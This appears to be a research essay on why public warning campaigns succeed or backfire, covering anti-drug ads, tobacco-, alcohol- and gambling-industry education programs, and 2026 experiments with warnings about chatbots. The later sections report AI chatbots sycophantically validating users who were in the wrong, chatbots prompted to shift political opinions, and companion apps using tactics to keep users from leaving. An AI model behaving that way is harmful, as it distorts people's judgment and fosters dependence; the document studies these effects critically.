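A fall in use after a campaign starts is evidence that the campaign worked only if use falls faster than it did before. Suppose, with invented figures, that use drops from 12% to 8% in the four years before a campaign and from 8% to 4% in the four years after it starts. The sponsors could truthfully report that use had halved, but it was already falling by one percentage point a year and continued to fall at the same rate, so the figures are not evidence that the campaign worked.

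The economist D. Mark Anderson checked the Montana claim against drug tests of people entering treatment and found no discernible effect among Montanans aged 15 to 29, according to the University of Washington's *New research shows massive ad campaign didn't reduce meth use* (2010). He thought heavier policing before the campaign was a likelier cause of the decline. Anderson and Elsea (2015), in *The Meth Project and Teen Meth Use*, extended the test to all eight states that had run such campaigns, using student surveys from 1999 to 2011. After allowing for the existing downward trend, they found little evidence of an effect among students as a whole, though Montana Mint, a local news site, reports that they saw some sign of one among white students.

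Advertisements like these can change attitudes in a laboratory. JJIE's *Meth Project Ads Effective at Preventing Drug Use, Study Says* describes an experiment in which college students saw advertisements with the same text and different pictures. Pictures that were both frightening and disgusting changed their attitudes immediately, but pictures that were only frightening did not. The experiment measured how students felt minutes later, which is different from measuring what teenagers in eight states did over several years.

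### Making the behavior look common

The best-supported explanation for the boomerang effect is that campaigns change descriptive norms, which are people's beliefs about how many others do something. An advertisement against marijuana implies that many teenagers use it, since otherwise there would be no reason to run it. A teenager who sees several of these advertisements a week might conclude that using marijuana is normal.

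The survey offers some support for each step of this account. Young people who recalled more advertising were more likely to think their peers used marijuana. Among non-users, 21% of those who believed that at least some of their peers used it regularly had started by the next interview, compared with 9% of those who believed that few or none did. But teenagers who believe that many of their peers use marijuana may have friends who do, and may be copying those friends.

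Even if the whole link were causal, the effect would be small. The share who thought few others used marijuana was about 9 percentage points lower among heavily exposed young people. Multiplying that by the 12-point difference in starting marijuana use (0.09 × 0.12) gives about one extra user for every 100 heavily exposed young people. At that rate, a campaign that reached tens of millions could still do a lot of harm.

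A campaign that opens with "most teenagers already use AI companions" would make the implied message explicit. It might alarm parents, but even if accurate, it would suggest to a 13-year-old who has never tried one that they are missing out. Average figures carry a similar risk, because someone who chats for ten minutes a day may worry less about their own use on learning that others chat for an hour. Campaigners could instead say that few teenagers talk to a chatbot late into the night or confide only in it, provided that surveys confirm this. The drug campaign provides little evidence on whether this approach works, because few of its advertisements stated that most teenagers did not use drugs.

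### Curiosity

A warning can also make people curious about something they had not considered. Over the whole campaign, exposure was associated with higher rates of starting marijuana in several subgroups, though not in the full sample. The association was strongest among 12½- to 13-year-olds, girls, African Americans and young people at lower risk of drug use. The idea was most likely to be new to the youngest and lowest-risk groups, so the pattern is consistent with curiosity, but it is equally consistent with descriptive norms. The survey did not measure curiosity directly. Hornik and Jacobsohn also suggest that the advertisements had little effect because teenagers had already heard so many anti-drug messages, which would leave less room for curiosity.

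Arousing curiosity is probably a bigger risk in campaigns about AI companions than in campaigns about marijuana. A curious child has to find a supplier to try marijuana, but can open a chatbot within a minute of seeing an advertisement. A campaign that named the apps or showed an affectionate conversation would in effect demonstrate the product. Campaigners could reduce this risk by sending detailed warnings to parents and existing users, and by leaving product names out of advertisements that younger children will see.

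### Reactance

Reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be restricting one's freedom, may make a teenager who is told not to do something want to do it more, or stop listening. The evaluation gives this explanation little support. Young people rated how attention-getting, convincing and important the advertisements were, and the average was 0.78 on a scale from −2 to 2. A campaign that mainly provoked resentment should have scored lower, but the researchers did not ask whether anyone felt bossed around.

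Other campaigns offer indirect support. "Above the Influence" and "truth" both avoided orders and appealed to teenagers' independence, and both have better results than the campaign that Orwin and colleagues evaluated. A cigarette company's "Think. Don't Smoke" advertisements were associated with stronger intentions to smoke soon. In an earlier trial of independence-themed messages, which the drug policy office cited in its letter, young people in eight communities with the campaign took up marijuana and alcohol at most half as often as those in eight comparison communities. These campaigns also differed in many other ways, including who ran them, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of giving orders.

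Telling companion users to stop would be more personal than telling smokers to quit. Someone who thinks of a character as a friend may hear the message as an insult to that friend. They can also ask the character about the advertisement, and an agreeable chatbot may well agree with the user. A message about independence, such as asking who benefits when an app keeps someone up until 2 a.m., seems less likely to offend them than "don't talk to AI". Reminders during a chat may also distress people who are attached to the companion.

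### Claims that users can check

An exaggerated warning can fail when it contradicts what people know. A teenager who hears that marijuana ruins lives but has friends who smoke it and pass their exams may stop believing other warnings too, including accurate ones about more dangerous drugs.

The evaluation does not support this popular idea well. On average, young people disagreed that the advertisements exaggerated the problem. Marijuana users, who were best able to check the claims, showed no boomerang effect. Exposure made no clear difference to whether they quit, cut down or used more. The idea also explains little about the Meth Project, since most teenagers had no experience of methamphetamine to compare with the advertisements.

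Credibility may matter more in warnings about AI companions, because so many people can check them against their own experience. Someone who has chatted with a character every evening for months without harm will notice that an advertisement linking companions to suicide or delusions doesn't match their experience. Trials so far have also largely found no harm, at least over a few weeks. Campaigners can still warn about rare and serious harm if they describe it as rare and explain who is most at risk. For example, an ordinary user has no reason to reject the warning "If you are thinking about suicide, a chatbot may miss the signs."

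## Education campaigns paid for by the industry that sells the product

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, ran "Think. Don't Smoke", the campaign associated with stronger intentions to smoke among teenagers who remembered it. Alcohol and gambling companies also pay to educate the public about their products, and AI companies now fund lessons in AI literacy. The evidence is best for tobacco, because researchers surveyed teenagers who saw the advertisements and could also read internal records that lawsuits had forced the companies to release.

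### "Think. Don't Smoke"

Philip Morris launched its campaign against teen smoking in 1998. California Healthline's *Philip Morris Anti-Smoking Ads Do Not Work, Could Undermine Other Prevention Efforts* reported that the company spent more than $100 million a year on anti-smoking advertisements. Most of them showed young people explaining why they didn't smoke. In one, described in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Philip Morris campaign against teen smoking backfires, study finds*, a girl turns down a cigarette and goes on to earn a black belt in karate. The advertisements did not mention addiction or long-term disease.

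Farrelly, Healton and colleagues (2002), in *Getting to the truth*, compared the Philip Morris campaign with "truth". They used two telephone surveys of roughly 9,000 young people aged 12 to 17, one before "truth" began and one ten months into it. Non-smokers who had seen the "truth" advertisements were more likely to rule out smoking, although the fall in their odds of intending to smoke was only marginally significant. Young people who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements had higher odds of intending to smoke in the next year.

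The foundation that ran "truth" commissioned this comparison of its own campaign with a competitor's. The study also relied on recall, which can be biased. A report for the foundation by Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich (2002), also called *Getting to the Truth*, gives some reason to doubt that recall bias explains the result. The Philip Morris advertisements appealed most to young people who had already decided not to smoke, and least to smokers and those open to smoking. If people remember the advertisements they like, recall bias should have made the company's campaign look better than it was.

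Later studies mostly agree. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* followed 16,327 students from 2000 to 2002. Those who recalled more of the Philip Morris advertisements were more likely to say they would smoke soon, but no more likely to have started. Fewer than half of the original students answered all three surveys, and smokers were more likely to drop out, which the researchers could only partly correct for. *Sustaining truth*, which used eight telephone surveys of 35,074 young people, linked the company's advertisements with more favorable views of the tobacco industry.

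The campaign very probably did little good. It is less certain whether it led anyone to smoke, because it was linked to intentions to smoke but not to a measured rise in new smokers.

### Advertisements that told parents to talk

Philip Morris also ran advertisements called "Talk. They'll Listen", which urged parents to discuss smoking with their children. *Effect of Televised, Tobacco Company-Funded Smoking Prevention Advertising on Youth Smoking-Related Beliefs* (Wakefield and colleagues, 2006) matched television ratings from 75 markets with surveys of 103,172 students between 1999 and 2002. The study adjusted for cigarette prices, smoke-free laws and other anti-smoking advertising. Two federal research institutes and a health foundation funded it, according to a press release from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group.

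Company advertisements for young people had little relation to what students thought or did. Those for parents went with worse results, especially among older students:

| Outcome in grades 10 and 12 | Odds ratio for each extra viewing in four months | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Saw smoking as harmful | 0.93 | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| Approved of smoking | 1.11 | 1.03 to 1.20 |
| Intended to smoke in future | 1.12 | 1.04 to 1.21 |
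| Had smoked in the past 30 days | 1.12 | 1.04 to 1.19 |

An odds ratio of 1.12 would raise the share of smokers in a class from 25% to about 27%. Cheryl Olson, a public health researcher who was a paid consultant to Philip Morris, pointed out in *An Insider's View of Philip Morris' Anti-Smoking Campaign* that this is a lot for one 30-second advertisement. She noted that the average student saw about 1.13 of the advertisements in four months, during which a typical young person watched about 366 hours of television.

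Her objection is strong. The evaluation of The Real Cost linked 35 viewings to 31% lower odds of a first cigarette, which is about 1% per viewing. Each viewing of a parent advertisement would have needed roughly ten times that effect, in the opposite direction. More plausibly, the students' exposure was a proxy for something else. Parents were the intended audience and probably saw the advertisements more often, so some may have given lectures that backfired. Or the markets with more of this advertising may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

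Olson also thought that such a large sample called for 99% confidence intervals instead of 95%. This matters less, because all four associations would survive the stricter test when recalculated from the published figures, though those for harm and approval only barely. A large sample makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't correct for hidden differences between markets. So the study is good evidence that the company's advertisements brought no benefit, but weak evidence that they did as much harm as the table suggests.

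### What the companies wanted

The tobacco companies' records contain little sign that they were trying to reduce smoking. UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002) describes an analysis of nearly 500 internal documents by Anne Landman, Pamela Ling and Stanton Glantz. In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, asked its lobbyists to rate the youth programs as a legislative tool. In a 1991 document, Philip Morris planned to judge its youth programs by whether legislators introduced and passed fewer restrictions on its sales and marketing. Landman and colleagues found no company study of whether any program kept young people from smoking.

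The documents also help explain the programs' message. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Big Surprise* (2023) reproduces a 1991 paper in which the Tobacco Institute called for the programs to reinforce the belief that peer pressure, not advertising, causes young people to smoke. Many programs presented smoking as a choice for adults, which left the companies free to sell to everyone over 18 and may have made cigarettes more attractive to teenagers who wanted to seem older. HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking* reports that Carolyn Levy, who directed Philip Morris's youth programs, admitted at a trial that the programs aimed to delay smoking until age 18.

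In 2006 US District Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major cigarette manufacturers had broken federal racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades. She found that the companies' prevention programs were "not designed to effectively prevent youth smoking," as quoted in the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. She also compared Philip Morris's budgets for 2003, when the company planned to spend $110 million on youth smoking prevention and spent more than $7.1 billion on sales incentives and promotions, or about $65 for every $1 of prevention. An appeals court upheld only part of the ruling, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*.

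A campaign that a company runs to improve its image could still put some teenagers off smoking. But the company has no reason to find out whether the campaign works, or to change it if it doesn't.

### Alcohol: cancer and "poor choices"

Alcohol companies usually pay other organizations to educate the public. Mark Petticrew and colleagues (2018) examined what 27 of these organizations around the world said about alcohol and cancer. They reported three tactics: denying or leaving out the link, misrepresenting the size of the risk, and steering attention away from alcohol's own effect on common cancers, according to *Reply to Comment on Maani Hessari*, which some of the same researchers wrote. Some organizations played down the link with breast and colorectal cancer while stressing rarer types, according to *Bibliometric Analysis of Corporate Social Responsibility and Its Impact on Community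 Health*.

Drinkaware, a British alcohol education charity that takes industry money, was one of the 27 and rejected the charge. *Accuracy of alcohol and breast cancer risk information on Drinkaware's website* (Larsen, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) argued that the analysis had disregarded the rest of the charity's information. Larsen worked for Drinkaware, and most of the co-authors held posts in universities or the health service. However, Public Health England, then the government's health agency and a partner of the charity, had similar worries. *The Perils of Partnership* describes emails from the days before the agency launched a campaign with Drinkaware. The agency's head wanted the two sides' medical advisers to settle whether alcohol causes cancer or only contributes to it, and wrote that the evidence supported "cause". The two organizations then agreed to commission a joint review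 of Drinkaware's website.

School programs raise a different problem, because every sentence in a lesson can be accurate while the lesson still draws pupils' attention away from the industry's role. *Distilling the curriculum* (van Schalkwyk, Petticrew and colleagues, 2022) examined the teaching materials of three programs whose providers take alcohol industry money. These were Smashed, a theater program sponsored by the drinks company Diageo that reported performances in more than 23 countries; Talk About Alcohol, which reported reaching over 700,000 children; and a program from Drinkaware. All three presented alcohol as a normal adult product that children must learn to use responsibly. They attributed underage drinking to peer pressure and poor choices, and included little or nothing about marketing, price or availability.

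The researchers picked these programs partly for their reach and, in two cases, partly because others had already criticized the providers, so their findings may not hold for every industry-funded lesson. They studied only the materials and didn't test whether the lessons changed how much pupils drank.

### Gambling slogans and internet safety lessons

"When the Fun Stops, Stop", a campaign run by an industry body called the Senet Group, was for years the best-known safer-gambling slogan in Britain. An analysis of its origins and wording, *When the Fun Stops, Stop*, found the message ambiguous. At different times the Senet Group explained it as advice to call it a day, to think again after betting too much or while angry, or to understand the risks. The slogan also assumes that gambling is normally fun, so it gives no cue to stop to someone who is enjoying himself while losing his rent money.

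Philip Newall and colleagues tested the slogan in randomized online experiments published in 2022. Gamblers in Britain placed bets with or without the message on the screen, and the researchers found no good evidence that it reduced betting. *Designing Improved Safer Gambling Messages for Race and Sports Betting* similarly reports that gamblers largely ignore generic slogans, particularly on signs inside venues, and that some messages backfire when they reach the wrong people.

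For technology companies, the closest precedent is Be Internet Awesome, a set of internet safety lessons that Google gives to schools. Lisa Jones, Kimberly Mitchell and Cheryl Beseler evaluated it with a cluster-randomized trial, which randomly assigns whole groups of pupils to receive the lessons or not. Pupils who had the lessons knew more about online safety and felt more confident about handling problems online, but their behavior did not measurably change. Pooled studies of health campaigns show the same gap between knowledge and behavior, so Google's sponsorship may not be the cause.

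### Why these programs achieve so little

One explanation is that a program that blames the user rather than the product leaves out the information most likely to put people off. Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich sorted anti-smoking advertisements into four styles and asked young people to react to them. Advertisements about the industry's manipulation and about long-term illness did better than the two styles Philip Morris favored, which taught refusal or described short-term effects. Howard Willard, who ran the company's youth prevention work, said its own research showed that immediate problems such as poor stamina were more persuasive. His claim has some support, since the Real Cost campaign later did well with advertisements that included cosmetic damage. But that campaign also covered addiction, which Philip Morris left out.

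A lesson can have harmful omissions even when the company paying for it didn't write it. Van Schalkwyk and colleagues describe how tobacco companies funded and promoted Life Skills Training, an independent school course that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended. Apart from one unit on advertising, the course dealt with decisions, self-esteem and peer pressure, so it suited the companies without changes.

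Distrust of warnings from the company that sells the product is a poor explanation for the tobacco results. *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, a case study of Philip Morris's program for smokers who want to quit, takes its title from that distrust. But young people who saw the company's advertisements thought better of the industry, which is the opposite of what distrust would produce. People also can't discount a campaign because of its funding unless they know who paid, and van Schalkwyk and colleagues found that the Smashed website did not disclose its funding.

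*What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?*, published in 2025, also suggests that content explains why the industry's advertisements do poorly. A "Think. Don't Smoke" advertisement ranked among the least effective, and participants, who may well not have known who made it, singled out its romance and humor as weaknesses. None of these studies ran the cleaner test of showing people the same advertisement under different sponsors' names.

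California's data on cigarette sales to minors are harder to interpret. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids cites a study of "We Card", the industry's program of signs telling shops to refuse underage customers. Shops with industry signs sold to minors much more often than shops with government signs, and did better only when they also displayed the government sign. Shopkeepers may have taken the government's sign more seriously. But nobody assigned the signs at random, and shops that were careful about the law may have been more likely to put up the government's sign.

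Weak measurement can keep a failing program going. By late 2000, 66% of American 12- to 17-year-olds could recall a specific "Think. Don't Smoke" advertisement, and 75% could recall one from "truth". Anyone who measured only recall would have called both campaigns successful. Laboratory work on gambling shows the same problem. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment with 92 students in which 83% remembered a pop-up message and only 16% remembered a static one. In another experiment, with 40 students, messages corrected mistaken beliefs about gambling but had no detectable effect on how people gambled, though with so few participants it could easily have missed a small effect. The alcohol programs advertise how many countries, schools and children they reach.

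### The case for company money

Companies can reach more people than most charities. Olson wrote that Philip Morris had given out 70 million brochures for parents, and that its website sent more visitors to the government's quitting resources than any other source. The company's prevention budget for 2003 was $110 million, more than the $65 million a year the government usually spent on Tips. Olson and other outside researchers reviewed the company's materials for accuracy and unintended effects.

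Companies can also reach people while they are using the product, which outsiders can do only with permission. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* compared two messages that appeared on a real gambling site after a player had made 1,000 plays in a row. A health department could advertise for years without reaching a gambler at that point. An AI company can likewise reach its users while they are using its product.

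Company money can also work well once the company no longer controls it. The foundation behind "truth" was funded by settlement payments from cigarette manufacturers, and its board consisted of governors, state legislators, attorneys general, health experts and a student. Kessler imposed a stricter arrangement, ordering the manufacturers to pay for advertisements admitting the facts they had hidden about disease, addiction, "light" cigarettes, nicotine and secondhand smoke. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* notes that these first appeared in November 2017, after eleven years of litigation and appeals, so a court order can be a slow way to get public education.

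Olson also made the fair point that critics can find what they expect to find. Public health researchers who have spent their careers fighting tobacco companies have their own commitments, and the foundation had a campaign to defend. That is a reason to prefer studies like the one by Wakefield and colleagues, whose funders ran neither campaign.

### Four questions for any company-funded program

The record suggests four questions to ask before trusting an education program that a product's seller pays for.

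An assessment of who controls an industry-funded campaign's content should cover who chose the material as well as who can edit, approve or cancel it. The tobacco companies' support for Life Skills Training shows that a sponsor can get a convenient message by choosing an independent course that already contains it.

An industry-funded campaign needs to name the product's own risks, because general advice about good decisions isn't enough. JUUL, the e-cigarette company, offered schools a prevention program in 2018. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids cites a study that found the lessons did not adequately cover the harms of e-cigarettes or the industry's marketing to young people. JUUL dropped the program after a public backlash.

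**May it recommend less use, or none?** Such advice costs the sponsor money. The slogans "Wait until you're 18", "drink responsibly" and "stop when it stops being fun" don't advise paying adult customers in general to cut down or quit. Philip Morris's guide for smokers who wanted to quit did better on this question because its main purpose was to refer them to outside help.

**Do independent researchers measure behavior?** Counts of brochures, pupils or views don't measure behavior, and neither do tests of knowledge. The researchers need data from before the program, a comparison group, and the right to publish whatever they find.

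| Program | Who controlled the content | Named the product's main risks | Could recommend less use | Independent measure of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "truth" | A foundation the companies did not run | Yes | Yes, though it avoided giving orders | Partly: the foundation paid for some of the evaluations |
| "Think. Don't Smoke" | Philip Morris | No | Only for minors | Yes, but not at the company's request |
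| Three alcohol programs for schools | Organizations that take industry money | Selectively | Moderation, and waiting until adulthood | None in the analysis of their materials |
| "When the Fun Stops, Stop" | An industry body | Barely | Only once the fun stops | Yes, years after the launch |

The first question matters most, because a company that controls the content can change the other answers later. If restrictions on its product become less likely, it may lose interest in warning people. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document showing that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements didn't work. The companies promoted the agreements anyway, to head off binding rules and gain credibility with governments.

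These questions come from a handful of cases, mostly about tobacco, so the same cases can't also prove that the questions predict success. Good answers also don't guarantee success. The US government's anti-drug campaign failed even though it would have done well on all four questions, but its evaluation did at least reveal the failure.

An AI company could meet the last condition more cheaply than a cigarette maker could. It could give a lesson or message to a random half of willing users and let outside researchers compare the two groups' usage records.

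## Experiments that warn or teach people about chatbots

Two large experiments from 2026 gave people a short warning about a chatbot they were talking to, and the results seem to conflict. In one, the warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot but hardly changed its effect on their judgment. In the other, a one-paragraph warning substantially reduced a chatbot's influence on people's political opinions. Neither experiment studied users of AI companions, but both are better tests of what a message about chatbots can do than any campaign evaluation, because the researchers assigned the warnings at random and measured more than whether people approved of them.

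### The effect a warning has to undo

Chatbots tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common this is and how it affects people. Given descriptions of things people had done or planned to do, 11 leading models approved 49% more often than humans did. Some of the descriptions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

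The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their lives for eight messages with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. The other two experiments used imagined conflicts and found larger effects. A warm, human-sounding tone did not change the effect of the flattery.

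These results all describe how people felt minutes after one conversation. Flattery may also do less damage in other settings. In the experiment behind *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants who consulted a measurably flattering chatbot made more similar choices on average, and more accurate ones where a correct answer existed. Making the chatbot more flattering weakened the effect on similarity. Personal quarrels, which people often bring to AI companions, are a harder case because the user supplies all the facts and nobody can look up the answer.

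### Labels above a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, repeated the live conversation with 2,610 adults, and this time everyone talked to the flattering version. Only the banner above the chat varied, and it stayed on the screen throughout. One group had no banner, and a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third was warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

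The table gives the effect of each banner, compared with no banner, as d. The last two rows include 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Chatbot seemed objective | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Would use it again | No clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
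| Felt in the right about the conflict | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willing to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Even the clearest effect was small. Moral trust fell by 0.18 standard deviations, which moves the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd. No banner changed how much people felt understood, validated and cared for.

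The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to call an effect negligible only if its confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. The two flattery warnings produced four results on feeling right and making amends. Only the longer warning's effect on making amends met that standard, and the other three results are inconclusive.

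The experiment had no group with an unflattering chatbot, so it can't show directly how much of the harm the labels removed. The earlier live experiment allows a rough estimate. Its published confidence interval implies that flattery raised people's sense of being right by about 0.6 standard deviations. A label that lowers it by 0.09 would reverse about a seventh of that increase, and a reduction of 0.20, the top of the interval for the labels' effect, would reverse about a third.

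Lower trust may not change judgment because only part of an effect carries over from each step to the next, which is also why health campaigns raise knowledge more than they change behavior. Cheng and colleagues found that people who saw an adviser as more objective were more swayed by its flattery, so making a chatbot seem less objective should help a little. But the labels lowered perceived objectivity by only 0.11, so any resulting change in judgment is likely to be small.

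The fall in willingness to use the chatbot again might matter more for a campaign. If people who see a label come back less often, they have fewer flattering conversations, even if each one sways them as much as before. However, Ibrahim and colleagues asked only what people thought they would do, and paid participants lose nothing by saying they wouldn't return to a chatbot they first used ten minutes earlier.

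### A warning that weakened political persuasion

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got a more encouraging result from 3,208 Americans. In their first experiment, 1,992 people gave their opinions on housing and zoning and then talked with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to change their minds. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against the person's starting position, or in a random direction if that position was near the middle.

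Some participants first read a general warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can have motives other than informing people, and can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning and also learned which side the chatbot would take.

Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48%. The absolute reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.4), which is only a quarter of the roughly 8.4 points that people without a warning moved on average. The 48% figure is higher because Orchinik and Rand calculated a separate percentage for each of 32 combinations of warning with topic or style of argument, then averaged the percentages, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In the second experiment each combination had only about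 27 people per group, so most of those percentages were very rough. A cautious reading is that the warnings removed between a quarter and a half of the change.

Some of the 8.4 points probably did not come from persuasion. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time, and the chatbot usually argued toward the middle. People who had just read about manipulation may also have guessed that the researchers hoped they would not change their answers. One item in the first experiment, a choice of which of two nonprofits should receive $100, was harder to fake, but it was one of five items in the overall score.

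The warning barely affected people's trust in generative AI in general, which fell by less than one point out of 100, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Why the results differ

The results conflict less once both effects are on the same scale. Assuming a typical standard deviation of about 25 points for opinions on a 100-point scale, a 2-point change is a d of 0.08. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated effects of 0.08 and 0.09 on people's sense of being right. Orchinik and Rand could detect such a small effect because they recorded each person's opinion before and after the conversation, which removes much of the variation between people, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked only afterwards.

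The warnings removed at least a quarter of the chatbot's influence in politics but perhaps a seventh in personal quarrels. The most likely reason is that the flattering chatbot was harder to resist. It agreed with people, so taking the warning seriously meant admitting that they might have behaved badly. People who were warned about the political chatbot, which argued against them, could simply keep the opinion they already had.

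People also seem slow to suspect a chatbot that agrees with them. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which participants tended to see flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. A 2026 study by Marvel and Ju, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, tested warning labels on flattering chatbots in political discussions. The labels did not reduce the overconfidence that the flattery caused.

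The two warnings also differed in whether they mentioned motive. Ibrahim and colleagues' banners described a chatbot's tendency to agree without suggesting a reason for it. Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned motives and manipulation, and suspecting someone of trying to persuade you is a well-known reason to resist. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) supports this, since writers relied less on an AI after the researchers suggested that it might have values of its own. But the political warning worked about as well in its general form as when it also disclosed the chatbot's actual aim, so people apparently needed only a reason for suspicion.

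A banner could also give a motive for the flattery, for example that the company earns more when users keep talking. This would bring the "truth" campaign's theme of industry manipulation into the chat. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test such wording.

A third difference is how each chatbot influences people. In the experiments that PsyPost describes, flattering chatbots made attitudes more extreme mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned one-sided information, so readers knew what to look for. In quarrels, much of what the flattering chatbot leaves out concerns the other person. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same study, found that its replies were less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view. A label can make someone doubt the reply, but it doesn't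 tell them how the other person felt.

AI companions mostly agree with and comfort their users, so the flattering chatbot is the better model for them and the smaller effect is the safer guide. The exception is warnings about the tactics some companion apps use to stop users leaving a conversation. A user who has already decided to log off is like someone who already has a political opinion, because the warning would only encourage the user to do what they already intended.

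### Reminders that the companion is not human

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a simpler message, which researchers call a disclosure reminder. New York requires companion chatbots to tell users at least once every three hours that they are talking to a machine with no human feelings, according to Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*. California passed a similar law, SB 243, in October 2025, with rules aimed more narrowly at minors.

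The experiments give little reason to expect that telling people a chatbot is AI will help much. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no measurable effect on anything Ibrahim and colleagues asked about, even though it stayed on the screen the whole time, which is more exposure than one notice every three hours. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a flattering reply swayed participants equally whether they believed it came from another person or from an AI. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, describes a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were just as persuasive with an AI label as with one crediting a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels.

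These results are not very surprising, because people who open a chatbot generally know what it is. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, two public health and media researchers, made that point about companion users in a February 2026 opinion paper. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, several studies show that people in relationships with chatbots know their companion isn't human and grow attached anyway. Many confide in it because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip at school.

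Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also argue that reminders could do harm. Users who get support from a companion can also feel sad that it is artificial, and a reminder may make an isolated person feel more alone. They fear that, in the most extreme case, a user might want to leave this reality to join the companion, a wish that appeared in the last message of one young person who died by suicide. They expect less risk in lighter conversations and want research on when companies should send or pause reminders.

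The first half of the argument is well supported, at least for short conversations. The second half is a reasonable worry, but there is little evidence for it so far beyond interviews, theory and a few terrible cases. It also conflicts somewhat with the first half. If reminders tell users nothing new, they are unlikely to have the effect the two researchers suggest, of making people confide more. A reminder could still hurt by bringing up, at a bad moment, something the user knows but prefers not to think about.

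Reminders might help people who are no longer sure whether their chatbot is conscious. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, using a friendship-seeking model for a month strengthened participants' belief that AI is conscious. A few users develop delusions about their chatbots, and it is unknown whether a notice every three hours would help them.

Disclosure in the chatbot's own words may do more than a banner. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 American children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two written conversations about a student whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot was warm and promised always to be there. In the other, it gave similar advice but mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings, and it talked about what "many students" feel. The children rated both on five-point scales:

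| Children's rating (out of 5) | Warm chatbot | Chatbot that stated its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed human | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant, but 67% of the children preferred the warm chatbot. The chatbot that stated its limits was preferred by 14% of children and 29% of parents. Children who preferred the warm chatbot reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the other, and their parents reported worse family relationships.

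The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure, because the second chatbot was also less friendly in every line. The children read someone else's conversation instead of having their own. Even so, their preferences suggest a problem for any company or country that requires the plainer style when others don't, because the children most likely to grow attached are also the most likely to look for a warmer chatbot elsewhere.

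### Short lessons about how chatbots work

Some experiments teach people about chatbots before they use one, which is closer to what schools do. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested this with Estonian students in their last year of school. Students were randomly assigned to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text that also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it. They spent about four minutes on the longer text. Both groups then solved eight math puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

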